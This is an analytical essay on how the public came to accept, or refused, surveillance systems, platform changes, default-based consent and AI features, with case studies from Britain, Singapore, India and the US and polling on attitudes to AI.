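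Most Britons therefore seem to have endorsed street cameras, though they overestimated how much the cameras achieved. Murakami Wood and Webster describe the effect on crime as extremely limited. A later review of 40 years of studies, published in 2019 by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, was more favourable. It found an average reduction in crime of about 13%, with the best results in car parks.

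Familiarity did make people pay less attention to the cameras. Goold and colleagues call the cameras "banal", meaning that people take them for granted and hardly ever discuss them. A supermarket's security manager told the researchers that shoppers "don't even notice" the cameras. He had an interest in believing this, and the researchers mostly interviewed people who made, sold or bought such equipment, but few people who have walked through a British town centre would disagree.

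Goold and colleagues find the British public's acceptance of street cameras puzzling, because the label "Big Brother" was already available when cameras arrived, and it later helped defeat the government's identity card scheme. The public accepted the cameras and rejected the cards within the same couple of decades. Even after thirty years of cameras, the public was not willing to accept every later measure. In 2025 the government proposed a digital identity that people would need to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, and ministers dropped the requirement in January 2026.

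### From recording streets to recognising faces

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored photographs, so footage can now show who was there as well as what happened. Every police force in England and Wales can run an image from a street camera through a national database of custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). This is close to a pure case of function creep in Koops's sense, because the use of the cameras has changed while the street looks the same.

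Live facial recognition is easier to spot. A camera, usually on a police van, scans the faces of people walking past and alerts officers when one resembles somebody on a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police first tried it in 2016, and by May 2026 13 forces were using or testing it, according to *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, GB News, 2026). In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture, which removes the van, the most visible sign that a scan is taking place.

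Parliament has passed no law specifically about police use of facial recognition, according to its research office, POST. People who object have gone to court instead. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. The Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024, which Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo also challenged. Thompson is a Black community worker whom the system had confused with his brother, and officers threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

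The claimants lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the judges had to decide whether the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough, not whether the technology had merit. They found that the policy was clear enough. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the police could cover and how well the system worked, because neither was relevant to the legal question. A critic worried about gradual spread therefore had no way to raise that concern. Court challenges have led to better rules for live facial recognition, but they have not settled whether the police should use it.

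The government opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025. Researchers at the University of Reading pointed out that, before it closed, ministers announced an increase from ten live facial recognition vans to 50, enough to supply every force. Alex Klaushofer complained in *The Spectator* that the consultation covered which technologies the law should permit, but not whether police should use live facial recognition at all.

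Public surveys on facial recognition go back to 2019, when the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* found that people knew little about the technology and wanted safeguards. The Home Office commissioned a large survey in January 2025, and Policing Insight published the results of a smaller one a year later.

| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
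| 2019 | 4,109 UK adults | Police use in criminal investigations | About 70% in favour |
| January 2025 | 3,920 people in England and Wales | Police use in general | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| January 2026 | 1,001 people in England and Wales | Searching for people on watchlists | Almost 80% comfortable |
| May 2026 | British public (Opinium) | Being wrongly implicated | More than 60% fear it |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend, but support was already high in 2019, when very few people had walked past a facial recognition camera. As with street cameras, most of the approval came before the technology spread. Support is closely related to trust in the police. In the Home Office survey, 81% of people with complete trust in the police supported the technology, compared with 30% of those with no trust in them.

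This support is real, but only 14% of people supported police use strongly, and only a quarter had heard more than a little about it. McDonald reported that almost 60% of Britons thought live facial recognition was a step towards a surveillance state. Unless opinion changed a lot between the two polls, at least a fifth of the public must hold that view and still support police use. Some of them may think the step is worth taking, while others may assume it will happen whatever they say.

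In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statute and an independent oversight body, and said the framework would support police in adopting new kinds of surveillance. William Webster, who warned about the normalization of surveillance in the 2009 article, now oversees police cameras as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the planned law but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable. He expects police to build facial recognition into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that English councils are already using more facial recognition while asking for more regulation.

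### A broken promise in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, to help officials find people exposed to Covid-19. In a survey reported in *Less than half of residents agreeable to phone tracking to fight virus* (Tan, 2020), 49% of residents accepted phone tracking without their consent, and 58% accepted the use of street cameras to monitor movements. In June, the responsible minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would be used "purely for contact tracing. Period.", a remark that later became awkward (Vulcan Post, 2021).

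On 4 January 2021 another minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, under a general power to demand evidence. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted that he had not thought of that power when he made his promise. Within the week the government acknowledged its error. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) announced a law restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, and parliament passed it in February.

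Police had the power to obtain TraceTogether data from the first day, so the system is not an example of function creep, though people often cite it as one. The promise to the contrary was wrong. The uproar then led to limits on that power. By April 2022, police had requested the data only once, for a murder investigation (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*).

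Enrolment kept rising after the scandal. Balakrishnan (2021) told parliament in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* that it had gone from 78% in early January to about 92% of people over the age of six by the end of April, and that only 1,155 people had asked to leave. These figures may not show forgiveness, because the government had announced the previous October that people would need the app or a token to enter most public venues, so anyone who left would have lost access to them.

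Interviews are more informative than enrolment here. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* analysed what more than 5,000 respondents said over eight months. When they discussed data security in 2020, they mostly mentioned location tracking, and later they mentioned police powers. So people had noticed the change and stayed enrolled. Some were acquiescing, but not all. In *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, a 50-year-old woman who disliked the idea of location tracking said she had downloaded the app because she trusted the government. Singapore shut the programme down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the data on the murder case.

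### How Aadhaar became hard to refuse

India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010. Each resident who enrols gives fingerprints and iris scans and receives a 12-digit number. Officials described enrolment as voluntary and said it would give poor people without papers a proof of identity.

Ministries and state governments then began to require an Aadhaar number for subsidised food and cooking gas and for wages from public works. The Supreme Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking one, and had to issue further orders in 2015. Parliament passed a law on Aadhaar only in 2016, when nearly a billion people had enrolled, and the government used a procedure that prevented the upper house from blocking it. In 2017 taxpayers had to link their numbers to their tax records, and the government told banks and phone companies to collect them too. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the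 requirement for welfare and tax but struck it down for bank accounts and phones.

In 2019 the consultancy Dalberg surveyed more than 160,000 households for its *State of Aadhaar* report and found that 92% of people were satisfied with the scheme. An investment firm that favours digital identity paid for the survey, but bias alone probably doesn't explain a figure that high, and many people did find that having an Aadhaar number got them their benefits more reliably. Around two-thirds also believed, wrongly, that the law required Aadhaar for bank accounts, SIM cards and school enrolment, so many of those who were satisfied may not have known that they could refuse to provide it.

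Aadhaar became compulsory in practice because each new requirement made it harder to refuse, and this did not depend on people getting used to it. The people who most needed rations were the least able to refuse. Some people suffered badly when the system failed. In 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after her family lost its rations because its card was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, which officials denied.

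### Systems that Americans stopped

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency started Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching through records of people's travel, purchases and much else. The agency did little to make the project look harmless, and gave it a logo of an eye on top of a pyramid, looking at the globe. A hostile column in *The New York Times* in November 2002 started a public controversy, and in September 2003 Congress ended the project's funding.

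Here the public saw the whole plan at once, and its representatives rejected it only two years after the attacks. The critics' theory predicts that rejection. It also predicts that parts of the research would continue under other names, as the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that they had at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. But those parts survived because they were secret, so the public had no chance to become more accepting of them.

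By then the NSA was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Newspapers had reported some of this in 2006, but few people knew its extent until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. Secrecy had also blocked legal challenges. Four months before the leak, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

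Once people knew about the surveillance, many turned against it. In Pew polls, approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and the NSA abandoned the more limited replacement in 2019. But in 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans. Britain had similar programmes, and in 2016 Parliament wrote most of them into law and added stronger oversight. Both legislatures at least made a decision, which neither could do properly while the programmes were secret.

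Opponents can also win a ban and then see it weakened. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime. Virginia also adopted a ban and then relaxed it over roughly the same period. Fear of crime explains these reversals much better than normalization does, because residents could hardly have grown used to a tool that their police officially did not have. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras, which even the relaxed rules did not allow.

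### Licence plates and doorbells

Flock Safety, an American company, began in 2017 by selling licence-plate cameras to neighbourhood associations that wanted to catch car thieves. Police departments then bought the cameras and shared their data, until an officer in one town could search for a car across much of the country. Every step was small and local, and a town council that approved a dozen cameras might not have realised it was joining a national network.

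In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police were running searches on behalf of federal immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. An audit in Illinois found that federal border officials had gained access to the state's data, in violation of state law. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies, and cities including Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts. Dozens of places had dropped their contracts by early 2026, but Flock says it works with more than 5,000 police agencies, so the great majority stayed.

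Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, let police request footage from residents through its app until January 2024. In 2025 it planned to bring such requests back in partnership with Flock. In February 2026 its Super Bowl advertisement showed how a neighbourhood's cameras could search together for a lost dog. Many viewers could imagine the same cameras looking for a person. Within days Ring and Flock cancelled their partnership, though Ring kept the dog search. Ring said the work with Flock would have taken more time and resources than expected.

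People had lived with both products for years but still objected when they learned of a use that alarmed them. Until 2025, many people who accepted Flock's cameras did so as a way to catch car thieves and did not know about the other uses, so they had not become habituated to nationwide tracking.

### Fear, benefit, secrecy and weak law

Fear is the most common rival explanation for the spread of surveillance. In *Control Creep*, Innes (2001) argued just after the September 11 attacks that policing and control keep expanding into new areas of life in response to a vague sense of insecurity. Fear fits the Bulger case and New Orleans well. But it does not explain why Americans rejected Total Information Awareness when they were still very afraid, and it is better at explaining why a government starts a surveillance program than why the program is still running 12 years later.

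Perceived benefit explains more of the lasting support. In the Home Office survey, 75% of people said facial recognition made it easier to catch criminals, while only 23% said it made them feel safer. People seem to value it mainly for its benefit to society. Support based on benefits people can check for themselves, such as a ration that arrives on time, is better evidence of learning than support based on a belief that cameras must be working because they are there.

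In some cases people had no attitude to measure because the surveillance was secret. Once they find out, the law determines what they can do about it. Germany's Constitutional Court gave citizens strong rights over their data in 1983, and Murakami Wood and Webster say that this slowed the spread of street cameras and gave opponents time to organise. In Britain, planning rules were the main restriction on cameras in the early 1990s. By the time people could bring privacy cases under human rights law, millions of cameras were already in place, which the same article calls "facts on the ground". The law may not explain all of the difference, because Germans also remembered the Gestapo and the Stasi and might have resisted cameras under any law.

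Gradual spread is hard to separate from these other causes because it usually accompanied one of them. None of these histories shows it turning a hostile majority into a favourable one, as living with the congestion charge apparently did in Stockholm. It affected institutions more often than public opinion. The Bornholm police, the Indian ministries and Flock's customers each took a step that seemed too small to need a public decision, and legislatures considered the combined effect of those steps late or not at all.

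### The missing cases

Any conclusion from this history faces a selection problem, because systems that people refused leave fewer records and are studied less. Suppose governments propose 100 surveillance systems, and opponents stop 40 of them before launch. Of the 60 that launch, 45 become accepted and 15 remain controversial. A historian who studies only the launched systems will find that the public accepted 75% of them, although it accepted only 45% of those proposed.

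A few of the systems that people refused are on record. In 2008 the French government created EDVIGE, a police database that covered people with responsible positions in politics, unions and religious groups, and withdrew it within months after demonstrations. Goold and colleagues mention GPS trackers for children, which did not catch on with British parents. The record also overrepresents disputed systems in places, because scandals attract journalists and scholars. TraceTogether, for example, is much better documented than a dull system that people are happy with. Secret programmes that never leak are missing altogether.

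The bias also affects which systems look gradual. British street cameras count as a staged rollout because later stages followed. If the French government had kept EDVIGE and widened it every few years, critics would now describe 2008 as the first small step. Because the government withdrew the database, the episode looks like a single large step that the public rejected. Counting only the systems that reached a second or third stage makes small steps look hard to resist.

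## How did online platforms win acceptance for changes their users opposed?

Online platforms have mostly won acceptance by keeping a disputed feature, adding settings that addressed some complaints, and relying on most users to leave those settings alone. Some users came to like the feature, while others stayed because leaving was hard. Platforms also publicly lost a few of these disputes, so this history is less skewed towards changes that survived than the history of surveillance is.

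### Zuboff's cycle

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of the process in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Surveillance capitalism is her term for the business of collecting data about people's behaviour and profiting from predicting and shaping it. She argues that companies in this business take over new kinds of data in four stages, which New Frame's *Relics of the third modernity* (2019) explains. In the first, incursion, a company takes something without asking. In the second, habituation, people get used to the practice and come to feel it is inevitable. In the third, adaptation, the company responds to any protests by making superficial changes to satisfy courts, regulators and public opinion. In the fourth, redirection, it turns the complaints into new rhetoric and design features that make it look accommodating.

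Her model case is Google Street View, according to DiBella's (2019) review of the book. Google launched the service in 2007 without asking the people whose homes it photographed. In 2010 it admitted that its cars had also collected data from home Wi-Fi networks, including parts of emails. Google stopped collecting that data and paid 38 US states $7 million in a settlement, but it kept taking photographs. In Germany, about 244,000 households asked Google to blur their homes before the service opened there in 2010, and Google soon stopped updating its German pictures. When it returned with new ones in 2023, far fewer people protested. This may reflect habituation, but Germans had also had 13 years to learn that pictures of their homes did them little harm.

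Zuboff's cycle is hard to disprove because she can call the result habituation if a company ignores a protest and adaptation if it gives way. A fairer test is whether the company eventually got what it originally wanted. DiBella adds that Zuboff argues against inevitability but says little about successful resistance, such as the walkouts by Google employees that ended the company's work with the US military. The Economist found her account useful but thought she "lays it on too thick".

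### Three disputes at Facebook

On 5 September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' activities into one constantly updated list. The same people could see the information as before, but they no longer had to visit a friend's profile to learn, for example, that she was no longer in a relationship. According to The Harvard Crimson, the main protest group had 284,000 members the day after the launch and more than 744,000 within about a week. One of the feed's creators told Fortune (2016) that about 10% of users threatened to boycott the site or delete their accounts.

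Facebook kept the feed, but on 8 September it added a page of settings that let users keep certain things out of it, such as new friendships, comments and the end of a relationship (Facebook, 2006). The protest's organisers told reporters that the settings met most of their basic complaints, according to International Business Times. In Zuboff's terms this was adaptation, but calling the change superficial means disagreeing with the organisers.

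Facebook users viewed 12 billion pages in August 2006 and 22 billion in October, according to David Kirkpatrick's history of the company. The rise is weak evidence that people liked the feed, though it is often cited as proof, because in the meantime students had returned from their summer holidays and Facebook had opened to the general public. The protest figures are not very reliable either, since joining a group took one click and the feed itself showed people which of their friends had joined.

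Facebook's Beacon, launched in November 2007, showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends unless the users noticed a small pop-up and declined. One woman learned this way that her husband had bought her a diamond ring. In December, Mark Zuckerberg apologised, promised not to broadcast purchases without explicit approval, and let users turn Beacon off. Fortune (2007) predicted that the controversy would go away if he stayed attuned to people's concerns, as the one over News Feed had. Instead, users sued, and in 2009 Facebook agreed to shut Beacon down.

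Beacon gave users much less than News Feed did, and it could embarrass them in front of people they knew. Users' opposition ended the part they could see, the announcements to their friends. From 2010, Facebook's "Like" buttons on other websites let the company see which pages its users visited without announcing anything to their friends. The move from Beacon to Like buttons is better evidence for Zuboff's cycle than News Feed is, because Facebook stopped publicizing users' activity but kept a way to collect data about it.

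In December 2009, Facebook asked users to review their privacy settings. For those who had never changed them, it recommended making posts visible to everyone. It also made some information, including lists of friends, public regardless of users' earlier choices. Facebook said that 35% of people who had never edited their settings did so when prompted, and treated this as a sign of engagement. The researcher danah boyd pointed out that the other 65% had accepted what Facebook recommended.

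The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users, partly because of those changes. In a settlement announced in November 2011, Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, but it did not have to restore the old defaults. By then the new defaults were almost two years old and Facebook had more than doubled in size. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the agreement. The episode fits Zuboff's account better than the other two, mainly because the regulator was so slow.

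### Why Google Glass failed

Google Glass was an eyeglass frame with a small screen and a camera. Google released it in stages, to selected American testers in 2013 for $1,500 and to any American adult in 2014. Some bars and cinemas banned it, and wearers became known as "Glassholes". Google used the word itself when it asked wearers not to be creepy or rude. In January 2015, Google stopped selling Glass to consumers.

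The public never began to get used to the device. Few people had one, so others rarely encountered it, and those who did could see the camera and object on the spot. People whose data a website collects usually have nobody in front of them to complain to. But public hostility may not have been what made the device fail, since a $1,500 gadget with few obvious uses might have failed even without privacy concerns.

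The refusal did not last. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica have since sold millions of pairs of camera glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans and cost far less than Google Glass. Buyers may have found them more useful, and bystanders may have become more tolerant or may not notice the camera.

### Uber's riders as a political force

Uber's users wanted its product from the start, and most of the opposition came from taxi firms and regulators. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses Uber as its main example of a company that makes changing the law a significant part of its business plan. Such a company enters a market where the law is unclear or unfavourable, grows until banning it would be politically difficult, and then asks its users to defend it.

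In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order from transport regulators to stop. It cut fares so far that it sometimes paid part of the cost of a ride itself. When Virginia ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote to him. Within 48 hours, the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

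New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which supposedly showed what service would be like under his plan. The button consistently displayed a 25-minute wait and then directed people to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the proposal.

According to Barry and Pollman, this strategy suits businesses that can add users quickly, reach them directly and appeal to many people. A popular chatbot can do all three. Their other examples include Airbnb, which spent $8.4 million in San Francisco to defeat a proposed limit on short-term rentals and had volunteers knock on 285,000 doors. Airbnb's policy chief was Chris Lehane, who is now at OpenAI.

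Some lawyers defend the approach. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that companies like these create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. A city council that debated ride-hailing before it existed would have heard mostly from taxi firms, because future passengers did not yet know they would want it. But a company's app reaches people who already like the service, and misses those who are affected only by the extra traffic.

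In 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in Austin, Texas, to replace city rules that required fingerprint checks for drivers. Voters kept the rules by 56% to 44%, and both companies left. They came back a year later, after the state legislature overrode the city. New York imposed a cap on ride-hail vehicles in 2018. Uber had become too big to ban in most places, but governments could still regulate it. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call this pattern "disruptive regulation", in which a newcomer disregards the old rules and then often gets a separate set of its own.

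### How defaults produce apparent agreement

Uber's riders had to order a car, but with a default, people can count as agreeing without doing anything. In an experiment published in 2001, Steven Bellman, Eric Johnson and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about other health surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, but about 96% counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to avoid it.

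Suppose some people would agree whichever form they saw, and others would leave any box as they found it. An opt-in form would count only the first group as agreeing, while an opt-out form would count both. In this experiment the second group was about 48% of people, so half of the apparent agreement under the opt-out form came from people whom an opt-in form would have counted as refusing. Likewise, a low opt-in rate does not show that everyone else objects.

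People leave defaults alone partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they read them as recommendations. Status quo bias also contributes, but the gain in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires was only 17 points, compared with 48 here. The students who answered those questionnaires had to choose an option, whereas people here could skip the box.

### What people chose when Apple asked them

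Apple changed the default for tracking on iPhones in April 2021. Until then, apps could read an identifier that let advertisers follow a user from one app to another, unless the user had turned on a setting that blocked this. Industry estimates suggested that between a fifth and a third of users had done so. After the change, every app had to ask users before tracking them, and users had to choose between "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

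Most users refused tracking, but companies that measure advertising gave different estimates of how many. Flurry reported that about 4% of American users and about 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking in the first weeks. Adjust reported that 16% allowed it in May 2021 and 25% a year later. AppsFlyer reported around 40%, and somewhat more later.

Much of the disagreement was about whom to count. Suppose an app has 100 users. Twenty have blocked all tracking requests in their phone's settings, 40 have not yet seen the request, and 16 of the remaining 40 allow tracking. One firm can correctly report that 16% of all users agreed, and another that 40% of those who saw the request did. The firms also worked with different apps, and people are more willing to allow tracking by some apps than by others.

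Even the higher estimates are well below the two-thirds or more who had permitted tracking under the old default. So at least a fifth of users, and probably many more, had been "agreeing" to tracking they would refuse if asked. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion that year.

Apple's question was not neutral, however. It used the unfriendly word "track", which Apple did not apply to the personalised advertising in its own App Store. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that the system burdened other companies more than necessary. Users also lost nothing by refusing, because Apple did not let apps withhold features from people who said no. The answers therefore show what people prefer when privacy is free, but not how many would pay for an app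 to avoid tracking.

### Digital resignation

Many people who object to data collection still give up their data. Marketers say these people knowingly trade it for something they want. Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this claim in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, using an early 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Ninety-one percent rejected the idea that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. That wording makes the exchange sound underhand, but 55% also rejected a milder statement that a shop could use what it knew about them to improve its services. On an average of three such statements, only 21% supported the exchange.

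Yet 43% said they would let their supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts. Acceptance fell to 33% when interviewers added that the supermarket would use the records to guess whether they bought low-fat food, and to 19% when it would guess their racial or ethnic background.

The researchers' explanation was resignation. They counted as resigned anyone who wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept having little. By that definition, 58% of the sample were resigned, as were 57% of those who took the supermarket's offer.

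The similarity of those two figures weakens the explanation. Together with the 43% acceptance rate, they imply that about 42% of resigned people took the discount, compared with about 44% of everyone else. Resigned people were no more willing than others to give up their data, and Turow and colleagues found no correlation either. Belief in the exchange did make a clear difference, since about two-thirds of its supporters took the offer. The survey is good evidence that many people who hand over data are unhappy about their lack of control, but not that resignation makes them hand it over. Resignation may better explain why they don't complain to politicians or regulators, though the survey did not measure that.

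Ignorance does not explain users' acceptance well, because those who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Many people did misunderstand the rules, and 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission.

Draper and Turow (2019) developed this into a theory in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They consider resignation a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. The name "privacy policy" is a plausible example, since it reassures people about documents that often let companies collect and share their data. It is harder to show that companies intend to produce resignation, but they benefit from it either way.

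Resignation seems to have become more common. *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that the resigned share of Americans had risen to 74% in a late 2022 survey of 2,014 adults, and that only 14% trusted companies to use their data with their interests in mind. The comparison is imperfect because the survey used a mixture of methods in place of the earlier telephone interviews, according to its full report, *Americans Can’t Consent To Companies’ Use Of Their Data*.

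People elsewhere may be less despondent. Internet users in a German study, which Grant (2021) summarises in *Data Capitalism and the User*, felt powerless in some respects but did not think protecting their privacy was entirely futile. Hoffmann and Lutz, in *Privacy Cynicism*, describe a related attitude that helps people justify using services despite serious concerns. Such cynicism is closer to rationalization than to resignation, because it eases the discomfort that a resigned person still feels about their choice.

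### When does continued use show real benefit?

Perhaps people kept using these services because they were good. The New Atlantis argues in reply to Zuboff that both sides gain when people use Google, because users get a reliable search engine and the company gets their data. In 2010 Facebook began sharing some user data with partner sites, such as the music service Pandora, so that those sites could tailor what people saw. A journalist who tried it for Fortune (2010) first thought "Creepy!" and then "Cool!". She compared it to caller ID, which had felt like a huge invasion of privacy when her family first got it, though she now never answered a call without it.

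Caller ID is a good example of learning. People could see exactly what it did, and callers who disliked it could withhold their numbers. Facebook's sharing was harder to judge, and EFF, a digital rights group, joined others in asking the company to make the sharing opt-in.

In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured the benefits of Facebook by paying American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to do it. Users who were merely resigned to Facebook and got nothing from it would have taken much less. But those who left became slightly happier, and used Facebook less when they returned.

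People may stay on a platform because everyone else has stayed. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others at their university kept using it. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone there, themselves included, to leave together. Their continued use looked like a strong endorsement, although on average they would have preferred that nobody used TikTok.

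Continued use is therefore good evidence that a service benefits its users when leaving is easy, real alternatives exist and people understand the terms. A rider who took Uber in a city full of taxis met these conditions fairly well, though her choice was not evidence of Uber's effect on anyone else. News Feed's users could at least see what had changed, but people mostly could not see that Facebook was recording their browsing through its buttons on other websites. Leaving Facebook also meant losing contact with friends on the site. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) argued that it was unrealistic and unfair to tell people to protect their privacy by giving up social media, search engines or mobile phones.

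### AI features and training data

Companies now introduce AI features in a similar way. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it had added its Copilot assistant to Office subscriptions, raising the price of the personal plan by 45%. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the change or cancel, when they could have kept the old plan at the old price. Customers found that option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to customers who switched to the old plan.

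Customers' payments for Copilot were not evidence of demand for it until someone told them about the cheaper plan. Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp offers even less evidence of demand, because users can't turn it off and so there are no refusals to count. In April 2025, Meta also told owners of its Ray-Ban glasses that the AI's use of the camera would stay enabled unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. Owners could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored, though they could delete the recordings one at a time.

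Refusing early matters more with training data, because a late objection cannot remove what a model has already learned. LinkedIn, the professional network, began using members' data to train AI in 2024, with the setting on by default. It suspended the training in Britain after the data protection regulator raised concerns. In November 2025 it extended the training to Britain and the European Union, this time with advance notice, but the setting was still on by default.

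Anthropic asked its users more directly. It had not previously trained its models on ordinary customers' conversations by default, but in August 2025 it told users of its chatbot Claude to decide by a deadline, later set at 8 October, whether to allow this. This was better than a setting buried in a menu, because users eventually had to answer to keep using Claude. But the switch allowing training was already on, beneath a large "Accept" button, whereas Apple's question had no answer preselected. People who pressed Anthropic's button without reading therefore agreed to training and to the company keeping their data for up to five years.

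The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent to tracking cookies. When Meta trained its AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, it avoided the need for consent by relying on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. A German consumer group sought an injunction, but a court in Cologne refused it in May 2025. The court's preliminary view was that Meta's interest was sufficient, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

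The ruling let Meta go ahead but did not find that users had agreed. Only 7% of German users in noyb's poll wanted their data used in this way. Meta could proceed without the support of the other 93% as long as most of them did not fill in the objection form.

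## Has living with AI made people more willing to accept it?

Americans use AI much more than they did a few years ago, and more of them are worried about it. Regular users often view AI more favourably than other people do, but many of them may have viewed it favourably before they started using it. The strongest evidence that exposure can win people over comes from San Francisco, where driverless taxis went from contested to popular in about two years.

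### More use and more worry

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who are mainly concerned has risen by 13 points, but not steadily.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
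|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and August 2023. Most Americans had not yet tried ChatGPT by then, so they were probably reacting to what they had heard about it. Over the next two years the share who had used it roughly doubled, to 34%, but concern hardly changed. Concern should have started to fall if people were simply getting used to AI, or kept rising if using it put them off.

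Other pollsters have found opinion of AI worsening more recently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

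Much of the rise in pessimism could have come from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from former optimists. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

The share of people who thought AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21% in both years, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026). But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The growing pessimism seems to be mainly about what AI will do, and people don't learn much about that by using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

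Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. But confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%, and the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Some of the growth in use was not entirely voluntary, since 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it.

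Average confidence stayed flat, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Using AI is unlikely to have had opposite effects on the two groups, since they have access to the same chatbots. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely explanation. Changes in national opinion can therefore reflect politics as much as people's experience of AI.

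### How many Americans think AI is moving too fast?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast, slow down or stop | Current pace | Too slow or speed up |
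|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 55% | 37% | 7% |

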